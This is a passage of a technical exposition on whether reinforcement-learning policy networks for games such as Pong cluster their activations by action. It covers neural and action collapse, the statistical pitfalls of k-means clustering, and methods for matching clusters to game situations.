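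One action's region can also contain several clumps. To look for this, Tětková and colleagues used a second score. They linked each activation vector to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path between two members of the same class, and counted how many of the points on it belonged to that class. In the last layer this score stayed below 100%, sometimes far below, although the straight-line score there must be 100%. For the wrist-sensor network, they suggest that some classes consist of disconnected groups of points. In a policy network, within-action clustering is meant to find such groups inside one action's region.

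### How training could pull a group together

The policy-gradient rule gives a reason to expect more than separability. At a step with action a, the direction in which the activation vector would have to move to make a more probable is

∂ log p(a) / ∂h = w_a − Σⱼ p(j) wⱼ

The gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to the last hidden layer's activations is the weights from that layer to the action's output, minus the probability-weighted average of the weights to all the outputs. The pixels don't appear in this formula, so two steps with the same action and similar probabilities get a push in nearly the same direction, even if the ball was in different places. Over many updates, these pushes could align the activations for all the "up" steps.

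Several things work against this separation. The push reverses when the return is below the baseline, and it fades as p(a) approaches 1. Training can also change activation vectors only through the weights, which every step shares.

In image classification, activations often do group by class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they got every training example right. The activation vectors of each class moved closer to their centroid, the centroids spread out at equal distances and angles, the output weights lined up with the centroids, and the network came to choose the class with the nearest centroid. They named this *neural collapse*.

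The centroids form a *simplex*, meaning K vectors of equal length with the same angle between every pair. If K unit vectors all have the same cosine c between them, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1), and the simplex reaches this limit. The angle is therefore 120° for three actions (c = −1/2), about 109.5° for four (c = −1/3), and about 101.5° for six (c = −1/5).

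These angles apply after subtracting the overall average. ReLU outputs are never negative, so two raw activation vectors can't be more than 90° apart, but centred vectors can be. Suppose three actions each activate a different unit, with centroids (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6). Subtracting their average, (2, 2, 2), gives (4, −2, −2), (−2, 4, −2) and (−2, −2, 4). The cosine between any two of these is −12/24 = −1/2, so they form a perfect simplex.

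But (6, 6, 0), (0, 6, 6) and (6, 0, 6) also form a perfect simplex, with every unit active for two of the three actions. A network could collapse completely without any unit being active for only one action, so collapse wouldn't support Phon-Amnuaisuk's claim that the units fall into three sets.

With three actions, the angles between the centred centroids aren't very informative. When the groups are equal in size, the centred centroids add up to zero, so if they are also equal in length, they are always 120° apart. The variation ratio is the better test for a game like Pong.

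### Does collapse leave anything to cluster?

If collapse were complete, every "up" step would have the same activation vector, and any clusters that k-means with k = 5 found among those steps would reflect only rounding error.

In practice, some structure within a label can remain. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took a standard set of photographs in ten categories and merged the categories into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs. They trained a network on only the five merged labels until it showed neural collapse by the usual measures. Then they compressed the last-layer activations to two dimensions and ran k-means with k = 2 within each label. The clusters matched the original categories so well that a linear classifier trained on them reached 93% accuracy on new photographs, about the same as a network trained with all ten labels. The structure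 was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

This is nearly the procedure of the Pong study, but with a known right answer. It shows that a group can be tiny compared with the distances between groups and still have meaningful parts. However, Yang and colleagues found that two network designs kept this finer structure and a third, VGG, did not. The parts were also less distinct when the merged categories resembled each other. In another data set, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, while buses, pickup trucks and trains were separate from them. For Pong, this would mean that two situations calling for "up" are easiest to find as separate clusters when their difference frames look very different.

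It is also uncertain whether collapse carries over to new data, such as a recording of fresh play. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports collapse on training images but not on test images, while Yang and colleagues cite another group that did find it on test images. The theory doesn't resolve this. Many of the proofs ignore the input images and assume that training can place each activation vector anywhere. A summary in *CÆNL* (2026) lists more realistic results, including a proof of approximate collapse for certain deep networks, but also conditions under which collapse occurs in a network that generalises poorly.

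### Action collapse in reinforcement learning

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, looked for the same geometry in policy networks. They define *action collapse* as the state in which all activation vectors with the same optimal action converge to one point, and these points form a simplex, as do the output weights. They expected it because the policy-gradient objective resembles the classification objective, with the action in place of the label and each example weighted by its return.

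Their main test was a simplified version of Cliff Walking, a standard task in which an agent moves around a grid. This version used a 2-by-4 grid with exits above and below its central squares, and they trained the network with REINFORCE. They also imposed three conditions: the task had a small, finite set of states (12 at most), all of which the agent visited; each of the four movements was the best action in the same number of states; and the agent encountered every state equally often.

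Under these conditions the network collapsed. The centroids and the output weights approached equal lengths and the simplex angle, and the variation within each group became very small compared with the variation between groups. The same happened in a discrete-action version of Car-Racing. Zhou and colleagues describe the conditions as necessary, but Car-Racing seems to conflict with the first one because it generates a new track for each episode. Either the conditions are stricter than necessary or something else about the task produced the collapse.

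Zhou and colleagues report no action collapse in Breakout and Pong, where the output weights became less equal in length and less evenly spaced during training. This result rests on the output weights, so it doesn't establish whether Pong activations cluster by action. The direct test would be the variation within action groups, but they give no value for Pong. In a footnote, they explain that they omit mean activations for both games because the activations are continuous and the program can sample them endlessly.

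The reason in the footnote is weak, because any recording has a finite number of steps, which can be averaged. Zhou and colleagues computed such averages for Breakout and Pong in a later experiment in the same paper. A more serious obstacle is that action collapse refers to the *optimal* action, which nobody knows for each frame of Pong, so the activations would have to be grouped by the network's own choices instead.

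The simplex may also be the wrong target for Pong. If the network had one output for each of the six commands, a simplex would put "up" and "up with fire" about 101.5° apart, the same angle as between "up" and "down". But "up" and "up with fire" have the same effect, so there is little reason for training to separate them. Uneven angles could therefore mean that the network has learned which commands are equivalent.

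Zhou and colleagues then imposed the geometry with a method called Action Collapse Policy Gradient, which fixes the output weights as a randomly oriented simplex before training, so that only the earlier layers learn. They prove that if the activation vectors could move freely up to a fixed length, the best position for each would be exactly in line with the output weights of its optimal action, even when some actions are much rarer than others.

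The proof leaves out how a network produces its activations from an image. Its result also can't hold exactly for a hidden layer that ends in ReLU. The vectors of a simplex add up to zero, so some have negative coordinates, which ReLU can't output.

With the output layer fixed, the average activations in Breakout and Pong moved towards the simplex angles. Scores usually improved too. For example, the best Pong score for a plain network trained by PPO rose from 10.9 to 14.7, but the final Q*bert score fell by 31% with another training method. Some of the figures need caution, because the paper lists Pong scores of 21.1 and 21.6, and a match can't be won by more than 21 points. Because the designers built the simplex into the output layer, these results don't show what ordinary training produces.

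### Imitating an expert

Activations cluster by action most clearly in networks trained by *behaviour cloning*, which learn to predict the action an expert took from what the expert saw. With a discrete set of actions, this is classification, so neural collapse should occur here too.

Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, start with a toy problem that, like Pong, has three actions. A car on a line must stop at a target as fast as possible, using full throttle, full braking or, once it has arrived, doing nothing. They trained a network on 5,000 examples of each action and plotted its last hidden layer, which had three units. The centred centroids formed a "tripod" with legs of nearly equal length at nearly equal angles. The setup guaranteed part of this result, because only one state calls for doing nothing, so all 5,000 examples in that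 group were the same input and gave a single point even before training. Also, with three groups of equal size, centred centroids of equal length must be at equal angles.

Qi and colleagues' experiment with the game Lunar Lander is stronger. The player lands a spacecraft with four actions: fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing. The researchers trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded 500 of its landings, and trained a second network to copy it from images. The variation ratio and the unevenness of the lengths and angles all fell towards zero during training.

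Qi and colleagues measured this at the output of the image encoder, with further nonlinear layers between it and the action. The convex-region argument doesn't apply there, so the readout can't explain the clustering, and the steady fall over training means learning produced it. But this network was trained to predict the expert's action for each image. A network trained by policy gradient has to find good actions by trial and error, and they leave that case to future work.

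### The choice of label

The same paper shows how much depends on the labels. In its planar pushing task, the network uses a small pusher to slide a T-shaped block into a target position. The outputs are continuous movements, so the data contain no ready-made action groups. A human expert's 500 demonstrations gave 55,480 training samples.

Qi and colleagues first grouped the expert's actions with k-means. They tried k from 3 to 19 and chose 5, which gave the best-separated clusters. But when they grouped the image features by these five labels, the variation ratio rose during training. The lengths and angles of the centroids did become more even, so a researcher who looked only at those would have reported a partial collapse.

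Then they labelled each sample with one of eight classes, based on whether the target was left or right of the block, above or below it, and clockwise or anticlockwise from it. With these labels and the same task and kind of network, the variation ratio and both measures of unevenness fell steadily. Classes based on how the block moved during the expert's next push also worked, though the groups were looser.

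A test for clustering can fail because the network has no structure or because the researcher grouped the steps by the wrong variable. The encoder in planar pushing seems to organise images by what needs to happen to the block, and quite different pusher movements can serve the same goal. In Pong, grouping steps by where the ball will arrive relative to the paddle might give tighter clusters than grouping them by action.

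A researcher who tries enough sets of labels will eventually find one that fits. Qi and colleagues turned to relative position only after the k-means labels had failed, though they justify the choice by arguing that the encoder should give the later layers information about what needs to happen to the block. Dividing relative position into 64 or 216 classes gave similar but weaker results. They also trained an encoder to cluster by relative position before training the whole network on 100 demonstrations. A real robot arm then succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 of 10 without the extra stage. Ten attempts is a small sample, but performance also improved in simulation.

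Activations may also separate poorly into groups when the outputs are continuous. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) finds that in networks that predict continuous quantities, the collapsed activations keep the continuous structure of the targets. Dividing such a continuum into five parts gives neighbouring groups that touch, even if the activations are orderly.

### When the actions have an order

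A simplex puts every pair of groups at the same distance. This is reasonable for unrelated categories, but steering slightly left is more like going straight than steering hard right. Ma, Obuchi and Tanaka proved in 2025 that in models that predict ordered categories, the centroids collapse onto a line in order of rank. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (Son, Kim and Seo, 2026) builds on this proof.

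Son and colleagues divided the direction to a robot's goal into five equal ranges, from far left to far right, and added a sixth class for goals out of view. Before the usual training, they trained the image encoder to place the five directions in order along a line. For comparison, they trained another encoder towards a simplex. On a simulated city route of about 200 metres with four turning decisions in a row, NoMaD, an existing navigation network, reached the goal in 48% of 100 trials. Adding the simplex stage lowered the success rate to 40%, while adding the line stage raised it to 74%.

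When the extra stage was ordinary classification into the five directions, success dropped to 16%, so the labels alone didn't produce the gain. Success also varied with the number of ranges, from 2% with three to 50% with seven.

These results show that imposing a line can help, but not that a line forms by itself. Son and colleagues also examined NoMaD without the extra stage. The most common positions of the five directions along the fitted line were in the correct order, but the groups overlapped heavily. Some ordering was likely because the line was chosen to best match the expected order. Ordinary training seems to produce a loose version of the structure at most.

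Pong's actions have an order too, since "still" lies between "up" and "down". In the two-unit network above, the outgoing weights for "still" point exactly midway between those for the other two actions. Such a network would fail a test for a simplex even if its action groups were very tight. A fairer test for Pong would compute the variation ratio for the greedy-action groups before and after training, then check whether the three centroids lie closer to a triangle or a line. Neither Phon-Amnuaisuk nor Zhou and colleagues report that ratio for Pong.

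## Are the clusters within one action real?

k-means always returns as many clusters as it is asked for, so the five per action in the 2018 study aren't evidence that the network had five ways of choosing "up". Clusters are real in the ordinary sense if the steps bunch together, with few steps in between. Otherwise the algorithm has cut a continuum into pieces, and a different k would cut it elsewhere.

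Chen and Witten (2022) show in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* that k-means can split even a single group into clusters. They ran it on random points from one round cloud and got three clusters with clearly different centroids. They also got six clusters from 1,500 images of handwritten zeros and five from 1,000 blood cells of one type.

### Cutting a continuum into five

Suppose only ball height varies among the "up" steps, and every height from 0 to 1 is equally common. With k = 5, k-means divides the range into five equal bins, with centroids at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The variance of evenly spread values is the squared width of their range divided by 12. That is 1/12 for the whole range and 0.2²/12 = 1/300 within each bin, so the clustering removes 96% of the variance even though there are no clusters. Heights of 0.19 and 0.21 fall in different bins, although they are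 much closer together than 0.01 and 0.19, which share one. With k = 4, the boundaries move to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

In general, k bins leave 1/k² of the variance, which is 25% for two bins, 11% for three, 6% for four and 4% for five. Researchers often plot J against k and choose the k where the curve bends. This curve bends at two or three, although the correct number of clusters is one.

Pong is likely to produce data like this because most of its state varies smoothly. The ball and paddles move a short distance at each step, and over many rallies the ball passes through most heights. If a network's weights also vary smoothly from pixel to pixel, its activation vectors trace continuous paths, and k-means cuts these paths into segments. The segments' centroids would look different, and a reader could easily name them "ball high" and "ball low".

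Pong has some real breaks too. The ball travels either towards the agent's paddle or away from it, and reverses abruptly when a paddle hits it. Another break comes from the plain network's motionless frames, which share a single point. Clusters that followed these breaks would be real, but they would come from the rules of the game and might appear without any learning.

### Measuring the separation

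The most common score for clusters is the *silhouette*. For each step, let a be its average distance to the other steps in its cluster and b its average distance to the steps in the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means the step is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, a value near 0 means it is on a boundary between clusters, and a negative value means it would fit better in another cluster.

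The five bins of ball heights have an average silhouette of about 0.56, higher than the 0.38 that *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* reports overall for its five clusters of human Atari play, where individual clusters range from 0.08 to 0.59. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the Atari data had six dimensions and evenly spread data generally score lower as dimensions are added. But a moderate silhouette doesn't establish that there are gaps between clusters, and the study treats its own clusters as coarse regimes, not clear-cut modes of behaviour.

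Silhouettes are a poor guide to k for the same reason. The average silhouette for the ball heights is highest at k = 2 (0.63). It is undefined for k = 1, so choosing k by the highest average can never show that there are no clusters.

The *gap statistic* can. It compares J with the values that k-means achieves on artificial data without clusters, usually points spread evenly over the same range:

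Gap(k) = average of log J for the artificial data − log J for the real data

Real clusters make J fall faster than it does in the artificial data, so the gap grows. For the ball heights, the real and artificial data have the same distribution, so the gap is about zero for every k and the usual rule selects k = 1.

Comparing the activations with artificial data can make them look clustered when they aren't, depending on the artificial data chosen. Suppose the real points lie evenly around a ring and the artificial points fill a square. Dividing each set into four clusters leaves 19% of the variance in the ring but 25% in the square, so the ring looks more clustered even though it has no breaks. Activation vectors that follow a curved path through 200 dimensions could produce the same error. A better test for Pong would be to feed the network artificial frames with the ball at evenly spaced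 positions. If the activations changed steadily from one frame to the next, there would be no clusters along that path. If they stayed nearly constant and then jumped, the network itself would have created the breaks.

### Repeating the analysis

Another check is to run k-means again from different starting points and measure how well the runs agree, using the adjusted Rand index. The index was low in Pravetz's work on Go. Low agreement is good evidence against taking the clusters literally. On the ring, the five arcs can begin anywhere, and if a second run places its boundaries halfway between those of the first, the index is about 0.375. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the clusters are real. The ball heights have no real clusters, but there is only one best way to divide them into five bins, so good runs agree almost perfectly.

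The centroids of independently trained networks can't be compared directly because the numbering of units is arbitrary, but the clusters can. The researcher shows both networks the same frames, keeps those for which they choose the same action, clusters each network's activations, and computes the index from the two sets of labels. Low agreement would mean that the clusters depend on the random starting weights, but high agreement could come from the game, since both networks receive the same images.

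A researcher can also compute the centroids from some matches and measure how far the activations from other matches lie from them. If the distances are much larger in the new matches, the clusters were fitted to chance features of the first ones. The ball heights pass this check too, because new heights fall into the same five bins, and the binning again removes 96% of their variance.

To find out what training contributed, the researcher needs to cluster an untrained network's activations on the same frames, grouped by the trained network's actions. A network with random weights would choose other actions and see other situations if it played for itself. If its clusters largely match those of the trained network, training didn't create them. Clustering the difference frames directly tests whether the network is needed to produce the clusters. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*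 supports such comparisons more generally. It estimates that more than 3,000 studies over a decade presented existing knowledge as a new discovery, and recommends testing each proposed discovery against a model built from what is already known.

However, raw pixels are a weak benchmark for Pong. If the moving objects in two difference frames don't overlap, the distance between the frames is the same whether the ball's positions are 5 pixels apart or 50. k-means could therefore miss the ball's position in the pixels but find it in the activations of a network that had learned only to respond similarly to nearby pixels. A stricter benchmark would cluster the steps by the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles.

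### How many observations are there?

A recording of 50,000 steps doesn't contain 50,000 independent observations, because each step is much like the one before. If the correlation between successive steps is ρ, and it fades by the same factor with each further step, the effective number for estimating an average is

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.95, the effective sample size is 50,000 × 0.05 / 1.95, or about 1,280. If the three actions are equally common and each has five equal clusters, that leaves roughly 85 effective observations per cluster. The true correlation has to be measured for each recording and may differ between units.

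Repetition lowers the number further. In a version of Pong without randomness, a greedy policy that always starts from the same position plays the same match every time, so a longer recording only adds copies. The check on new matches is then worthless too, because they are identical to the recorded ones.

Treating related measurements as independent is called *pseudoreplication*. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. For a game recording, the simplest precaution is to treat whole matches as the units of analysis, for example by checking whether each cluster appears in most matches.

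### Double dipping

Testing whether the clusters of "up" steps differ can't show that they are real, because k-means splits the steps in a way that always makes the clusters differ. Even when 1,000 ball heights are evenly spread, the averages of neighbouring bins are about 35 standard errors apart, which would count as overwhelming evidence in an ordinary test.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call using the same data to select something and then test it *double dipping*. In one demonstration, they scanned people's brains while they judged pictures in two different ways. They used all the scans to select the responsive points in one brain region, then used half the scans to predict which task people were doing in the other half. Accuracy was above 90%, but replacing the scans with random numbers gave equivalent results. After they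 corrected the selection, accuracy on the task fell to chance for both the real scans and the random numbers, although they could still identify the type of picture from the real scans about 75% of the time. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis with this flaw.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* has an example closer to within-action clustering. Researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons, so they split the neurons by how active they were before the treatment. The quiet neurons seem to become more active and the busy ones less active. Chance alone can produce this pattern, because many neurons with unusually low or high first readings will give more typical readings the second time.

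Kriegeskorte and colleagues mainly recommend testing on independent data, but simply splitting the data doesn't solve the problem for clusters. If a researcher finds centroids in half of the steps, assigns the other half to the nearest centroid, and then tests that half for differences, Chen and Witten explain that the second half is still grouped by the same values being tested. New ball heights would again fall into bins whose averages are 0.2 apart.

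An ordinary test compares the distance between two centroids with all the distances that noise could produce. Chen and Witten's test compares it only with those at which k-means would have found the same clusters. To find these distances, they move the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centroids and work out when every round of the algorithm gives the same result as on the recorded data. In one example, the centroids were 4.37 apart, and k-means returned the same clusters whenever the distance was above 3.59. The p-value is then the probability that noise gives a distance of at least 4.37, given that it gives one above 3.59. On the blood cells of one type, the ordinary test showed all five clusters to be distinct, while the new test showed no significant differences. On a mixture of four handwritten digits, where the clusters roughly matched the digits, both tests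 showed differences.

The method tests one pair of clusters at a time, but five clusters form ten pairs. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) addresses testing multiple pairs.

The test assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that observations are independent. Neither assumption fits a Pong recording, because ReLU units often output exactly zero and successive steps are correlated. *Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (González-Delgado, Deronzier and colleagues, 2023) shows that ignoring dependence can produce too many false positives, although its version of the test still worked reasonably well when it ignored correlations of 0.1 to 0.5 between successive observations. The correlation in Pong could be far higher, but keeping only every 14th step would reduce a correlation of 0.95 to about 0.49.

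Even a valid test wouldn't settle whether the clusters are real. It tests whether two clusters have different underlying averages, which is also true of neighboring bins cut from a continuum. The ball is higher in one bin than in the next, so with enough data the test would correctly report a difference, even though there is no gap between the bins. The test guards against mistaking noise for clusters, but a smooth range could still be mistaken for separate kinds of step.

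### Pictures of the activations

Many papers use a two-dimensional map made by t-SNE or UMAP as evidence for their clusters. t-SNE turns the distances from each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours, then arranges the points in the map so that their neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. A setting called *perplexity* determines roughly how many neighbours count. UMAP builds a network of nearest neighbours and lays it out in a similar way.

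A map may show a ring or a long strand where k-means would return only five roundish clusters. It can also show small groups that k-means has merged with larger ones.

But both methods distort large distances to preserve small ones, so the width of a clump and the space between clumps on the map are poor guides to the real distances. With a low perplexity, even random points can form clumps. In game recordings, a step's nearest neighbours are also often the steps just before and after it, so a strand on the map may be a single rally rather than one kind of situation.

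Colouring the map by cluster adds little evidence that the clusters are real, because k-means and the map both use the same distances and so tend to agree. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* includes such a map, made from 10,000 steps. Its five clusters occupy different regions, but only one is somewhat separated from its neighbours. *Graying the black box* clustered points by their positions on a map, so any distortion in the map carried over into the clusters.

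### Playing with centroids

A more practical check is to replace each activation vector with the centroid of its cluster while the agent plays, and pass the centroid to the next layer. If the agent still plays well, the clusters keep the information it needs.

This test can't show whether within-action clusters at the last hidden layer are real. The activations that produce a given greedy action form a convex region, so the centroid of any cluster of them lies in the same region and produces the same action. The agent would play exactly the same match with five clusters per action, with one, or with steps assigned to clusters at random within each action group. Only the action probabilities and any value estimate could change, and the change in probabilities would matter if the policy sampled its actions.

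The test becomes informative if the program chooses the nearest centroid without knowing the action. The two-unit network described earler had "up" steps at (3, 1.9) and (12, 1) and a "still" step at (3, 2.1). With one centroid per action, "up" is at (7.5, 1.45) and "still" at (3, 2.1). The first "up" step is nearest to the "still" centroid, so the paddle would wrongly stay still. With two clusters in the "up" group, that step has its own centroid, so the paddle correctly moves up. A researcher could measure how the score changes with k and compare it with the score for random clusters. *Graying the black box* also used this kind of control.

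Replacement is also informative at earlier layers, where the average of two "up" vectors can produce the action "down". It is an even harder test in a *recurrent* network, which carries a memory vector from one step to the next, because an error at one step can affect all later steps.

### Turning networks into finite-state machines

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, ran a test of this kind on recurrent networks that played six deterministic Atari games. They trained a small extra network to compress the memory vector into 64 or 128 units, each limited to −1, 0 or +1, and then to reconstruct the vector. A second small network did the same for the features of the screen. They inserted both into the playing network, so that it had to work with the reconstructions. They didn't use k-means or choose the number of states in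 advance.

Each combination of memory outputs counts as one state. With 64 units there are about 3 × 10³⁰ possible combinations, but the Pong network visited fewer than 400. Where the score dropped, Koul and colleagues retrained the modified network to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they merged states that were interchangeable for choosing actions. The ranges cover four sizes of the extra networks:

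| Game | Original score | Score before retraining | Final score | States visited | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

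The scores before retraining are the best evidence about the original networks. In Pong, reducing the memory and screen features to discrete values lowered the score by a single point, so the finer details hardly mattered. In Breakout, the same change ruined the play. Retraining recovered about half of the original score, which shows that a network can play fairly well with discrete states but not that the original network had them.

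Koul and colleagues traced the remaining losses to poor reconstruction in rare situations. After clearing the first wall in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the modified network never did. k-means has the same weakness because its objective, J, adds up errors over all steps, so errors on a few crucial steps barely affect it.

The number of states also depends on the method. Koul and colleagues tested their procedure on artificial tasks with known solutions, and after states were merged, the resulting machine was exactly right in 11 of 12 cases. Before merging, however, the procedure produced between 23 and 91 states for a task that needed ten, depending on the size of the extra networks.

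The smallest Pong machine has three states, one for each action. The current screen alone determines the next state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy didn't need its memory. The merging also removed every distinction within an action, so Pong has no within-action clusters if choosing the action is all that matters.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue that such small machines make it hard to see how a policy works. In their minimal Pong machine, for example, four quite different frames led to the same state. They therefore studied the unmerged states and looked for *decision points*, where the next state depends on what is on the screen. They removed the branches at each decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and kept each removal that didn't lower the score.

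One version of the Pong machine had 383 states and no decision points. Another had 384 states and two decision points, and removing branches left it with 271 states and no decision points. Both scored 21 throughout. A machine without decision points plays a fixed sequence of moves, whatever is on the screen. The same happened in all seven Atari games studied, again in versions without randomness. The Pong policy won every point with nearly the same shot. Its main decision depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and either branch would have won.

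The two studies therefore describe similar Pong policies in opposite ways, one as needing only the screen and the other as needing only memory. Both descriptions work because, when a match always unfolds the same way, the screen and the point in the match can each be inferred from the other. A machine with three states and one with 383 both win 21 to 0, so the score can't show which set of states is real.

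Randomness changes the result. In Lunar Lander, where the outcome of a move is less predictable, Danesh and colleagues could remove only 11 of 195 decision points in one version and 19 of 249 in the other. When they tried Atari games with randomness, most states appeared in only one match. They suggest that their method may need improvement, or that the networks store many separate action sequences and respond to a new screen with the closest stored one. In the second case, there would be no small set of clusters to find.

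## What game situations do the clusters correspond to?

The simplest way to find out what game situation a cluster corresponds to is to save the screen image with each activation vector, then look for something the cluster's frames share. A random sample of frames is fairer than the frames nearest the centroid, which make any cluster look more uniform than it is. Phon-Amnuaisuk's published figure contains only activations, so it doesn't show what the ball was doing in any of the 15 Pong clusters.

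Averaging a cluster's frames is quicker than viewing each one. Objects that are in the same place in most frames stay sharp in the average, and objects that move around fade into the background. Like a centroid, the average can mislead. If the ball is near the top in half the frames and near the bottom in the other half, the average image has two faint balls, and the average ball position is in the middle of the screen, where the ball never was.

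Both methods rely on a person to notice a pattern and name it, and people can find a plausible name for almost any group of frames. A stricter method is to compare the clusters with a record of the game's state.

### Reading the state from the console's memory

The Atari console's memory holds information such as the positions of objects, the score and the number of lives. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used annotated copies of the games' program code to work out which bytes hold what. They labelled 308 variables in 22 games. Pong has six: the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles, the ball's two coordinates, and the two scores. Breakout has 35, most of them for the bricks.

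With these labels, a program can attach the ball's position to every recorded step, and the researcher can check whether "ball high" accurately describes a cluster. The labels for Pong don't include the ball's direction, so the researcher has to calculate it from the change in position since the previous step.

The scores are a useful check on the method. Karpathy's program crops them out of the image, so a plain Pong network doesn't receive them as input. If the clusters still match the score, something else about the play must differ between early and late points.

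### What a cluster adds to the action

Clusters inside an action group will match some variables for an uninteresting reason. A competent paddle moves up mostly when the ball is above it, so nearly every "up" cluster will consist mostly of steps with the ball above the paddle. The useful quantity is how much the cluster reveals about a variable *once the action is known*. This is the *conditional mutual information*:

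I(C; X | A) = H(X | A) − H(X | A, C)

C is the cluster, X is the game variable and A is the action. H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of the two values occurs 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The first term is the uncertainty about X when only the action is known, averaged over the actions. The second is the uncertainty about X when the cluster is known too.

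Suppose the paddle moves up at 400 of 1,000 steps, and k-means divides those steps into two clusters:

| | Ball in top half | Ball in bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" cluster 1 | 180 | 20 |
| "Up" cluster 2 | 20 | 180 |

Knowing only that the paddle moved up leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which half of the screen the ball is in. Knowing the cluster as well leaves 0.47 bits, so the "up" clusters provide 0.53 bits of information. If the clusters for the other two actions are unrelated to ball height, the average information over all steps is 0.4 × 0.53, or 0.21 bits.

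Now suppose that the paddle only moves up or down, equally often, and that the ball is in the top half at 90% of the steps in every "up" cluster and 10% of the steps in every "down" cluster. Knowing the cluster again reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, but knowing the action alone reduces it by the same amount, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

Estimates of this quantity are too high on average, because random variation also makes clusters differ. With three actions, five clusters per action and ball height divided into 16 bands, the excess is roughly 180 / (2 ln 2 × n) bits, where n is the number of independent observations. That is 0.003 bits for 50,000 independent steps, but about 0.1 bits if the steps are equivalent to 1,280 independent ones, as in the earlier example. To estimate the excess directly, the researcher can list the "up" steps in order, shift the cluster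 labels along the list by a random amount, and recalculate. This preserves the labels' order in time but breaks their link with the ball.

Even a high value doesn't show that the network tracks the variable, because variables in a game are correlated, as the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle are in Pong.

### Three Atari games in detail

The most thorough attempt to match activations to game situations is *Graying the black box*, by Tom Zahavy, Nir Baram and Shie Mannor. They studied *deep Q-networks*, which are trained to predict the total discounted reward that will follow each action and normally play the action with the highest prediction. They recorded the 512 outputs of the last hidden layer at each state.

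They first reduced the 512 dimensions to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then used t-SNE to make a two-dimensional map. They coloured the map by features they had hand-coded for each game. For Breakout, these included the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks, and whether a clear tunnel ran through the wall. Clicking on a point showed its frame and a *saliency map*, which marks the pixels to which the predicted reward is most sensitive.

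They also built an automatic version, which ran k-means on each state's map coordinates and predicted reward. Instead of assigning each state to the centroid closest to that state alone, they used the centroid closest to the whole window of states from w steps before it to w steps after it. This makes a state less likely to be separated from the states just before and after it. They tried values of w from 1 to 7 and various numbers of clusters, then chose a model that ranked well on four measures: how well it predicted rewards, how tight the clusters were, how rarely play left a cluster, and how predictable the next cluster was.

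None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better. This is a weak test, because random labels scatter consecutive steps across clusters, which lowers their scores on at least three of the four measures. Clusters made by cutting the recording into blocks of time would have been a harder comparison.

In Breakout, a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces above the bricks and scores quickly. Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters for digging a tunnel on the left, which differed in the ball's position and direction. Play stayed in these clusters until the tunnel was finished, and the predicted reward rose as fewer bricks remained in the way. Play then moved to four other clusters, which differed mainly in whether the ball was above or below the bricks.

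One of those four clusters came from a bug in the emulator, the program that imitates the console. The bug sometimes lets the ball through a tunnel that isn't fully open. The network predicted high rewards for these states, as it did for the other states after the tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represents the game's dynamics and not only its pixels. That is possible, but the pixels also show the ball above the bricks, which could explain the high prediction by itself.

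In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, collects divers and surfaces for oxygen. The player loses a life by surfacing without a diver. The network scored about 5,000, compared with about 100,000 for human experts, and the clusters helped explain why. They separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver, so the network did detect divers. But its predicted reward didn't rise when a diver was on board or within reach. The agent never collected more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six, and it sometimes shot at them. Zahavy and colleagues concluded from the saliency maps that it sometimes mistook divers for enemies.

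"Has a diver" correctly describes the states in the cluster, but a reader could easily infer too much from the name and conclude that the network had learned what divers are for.

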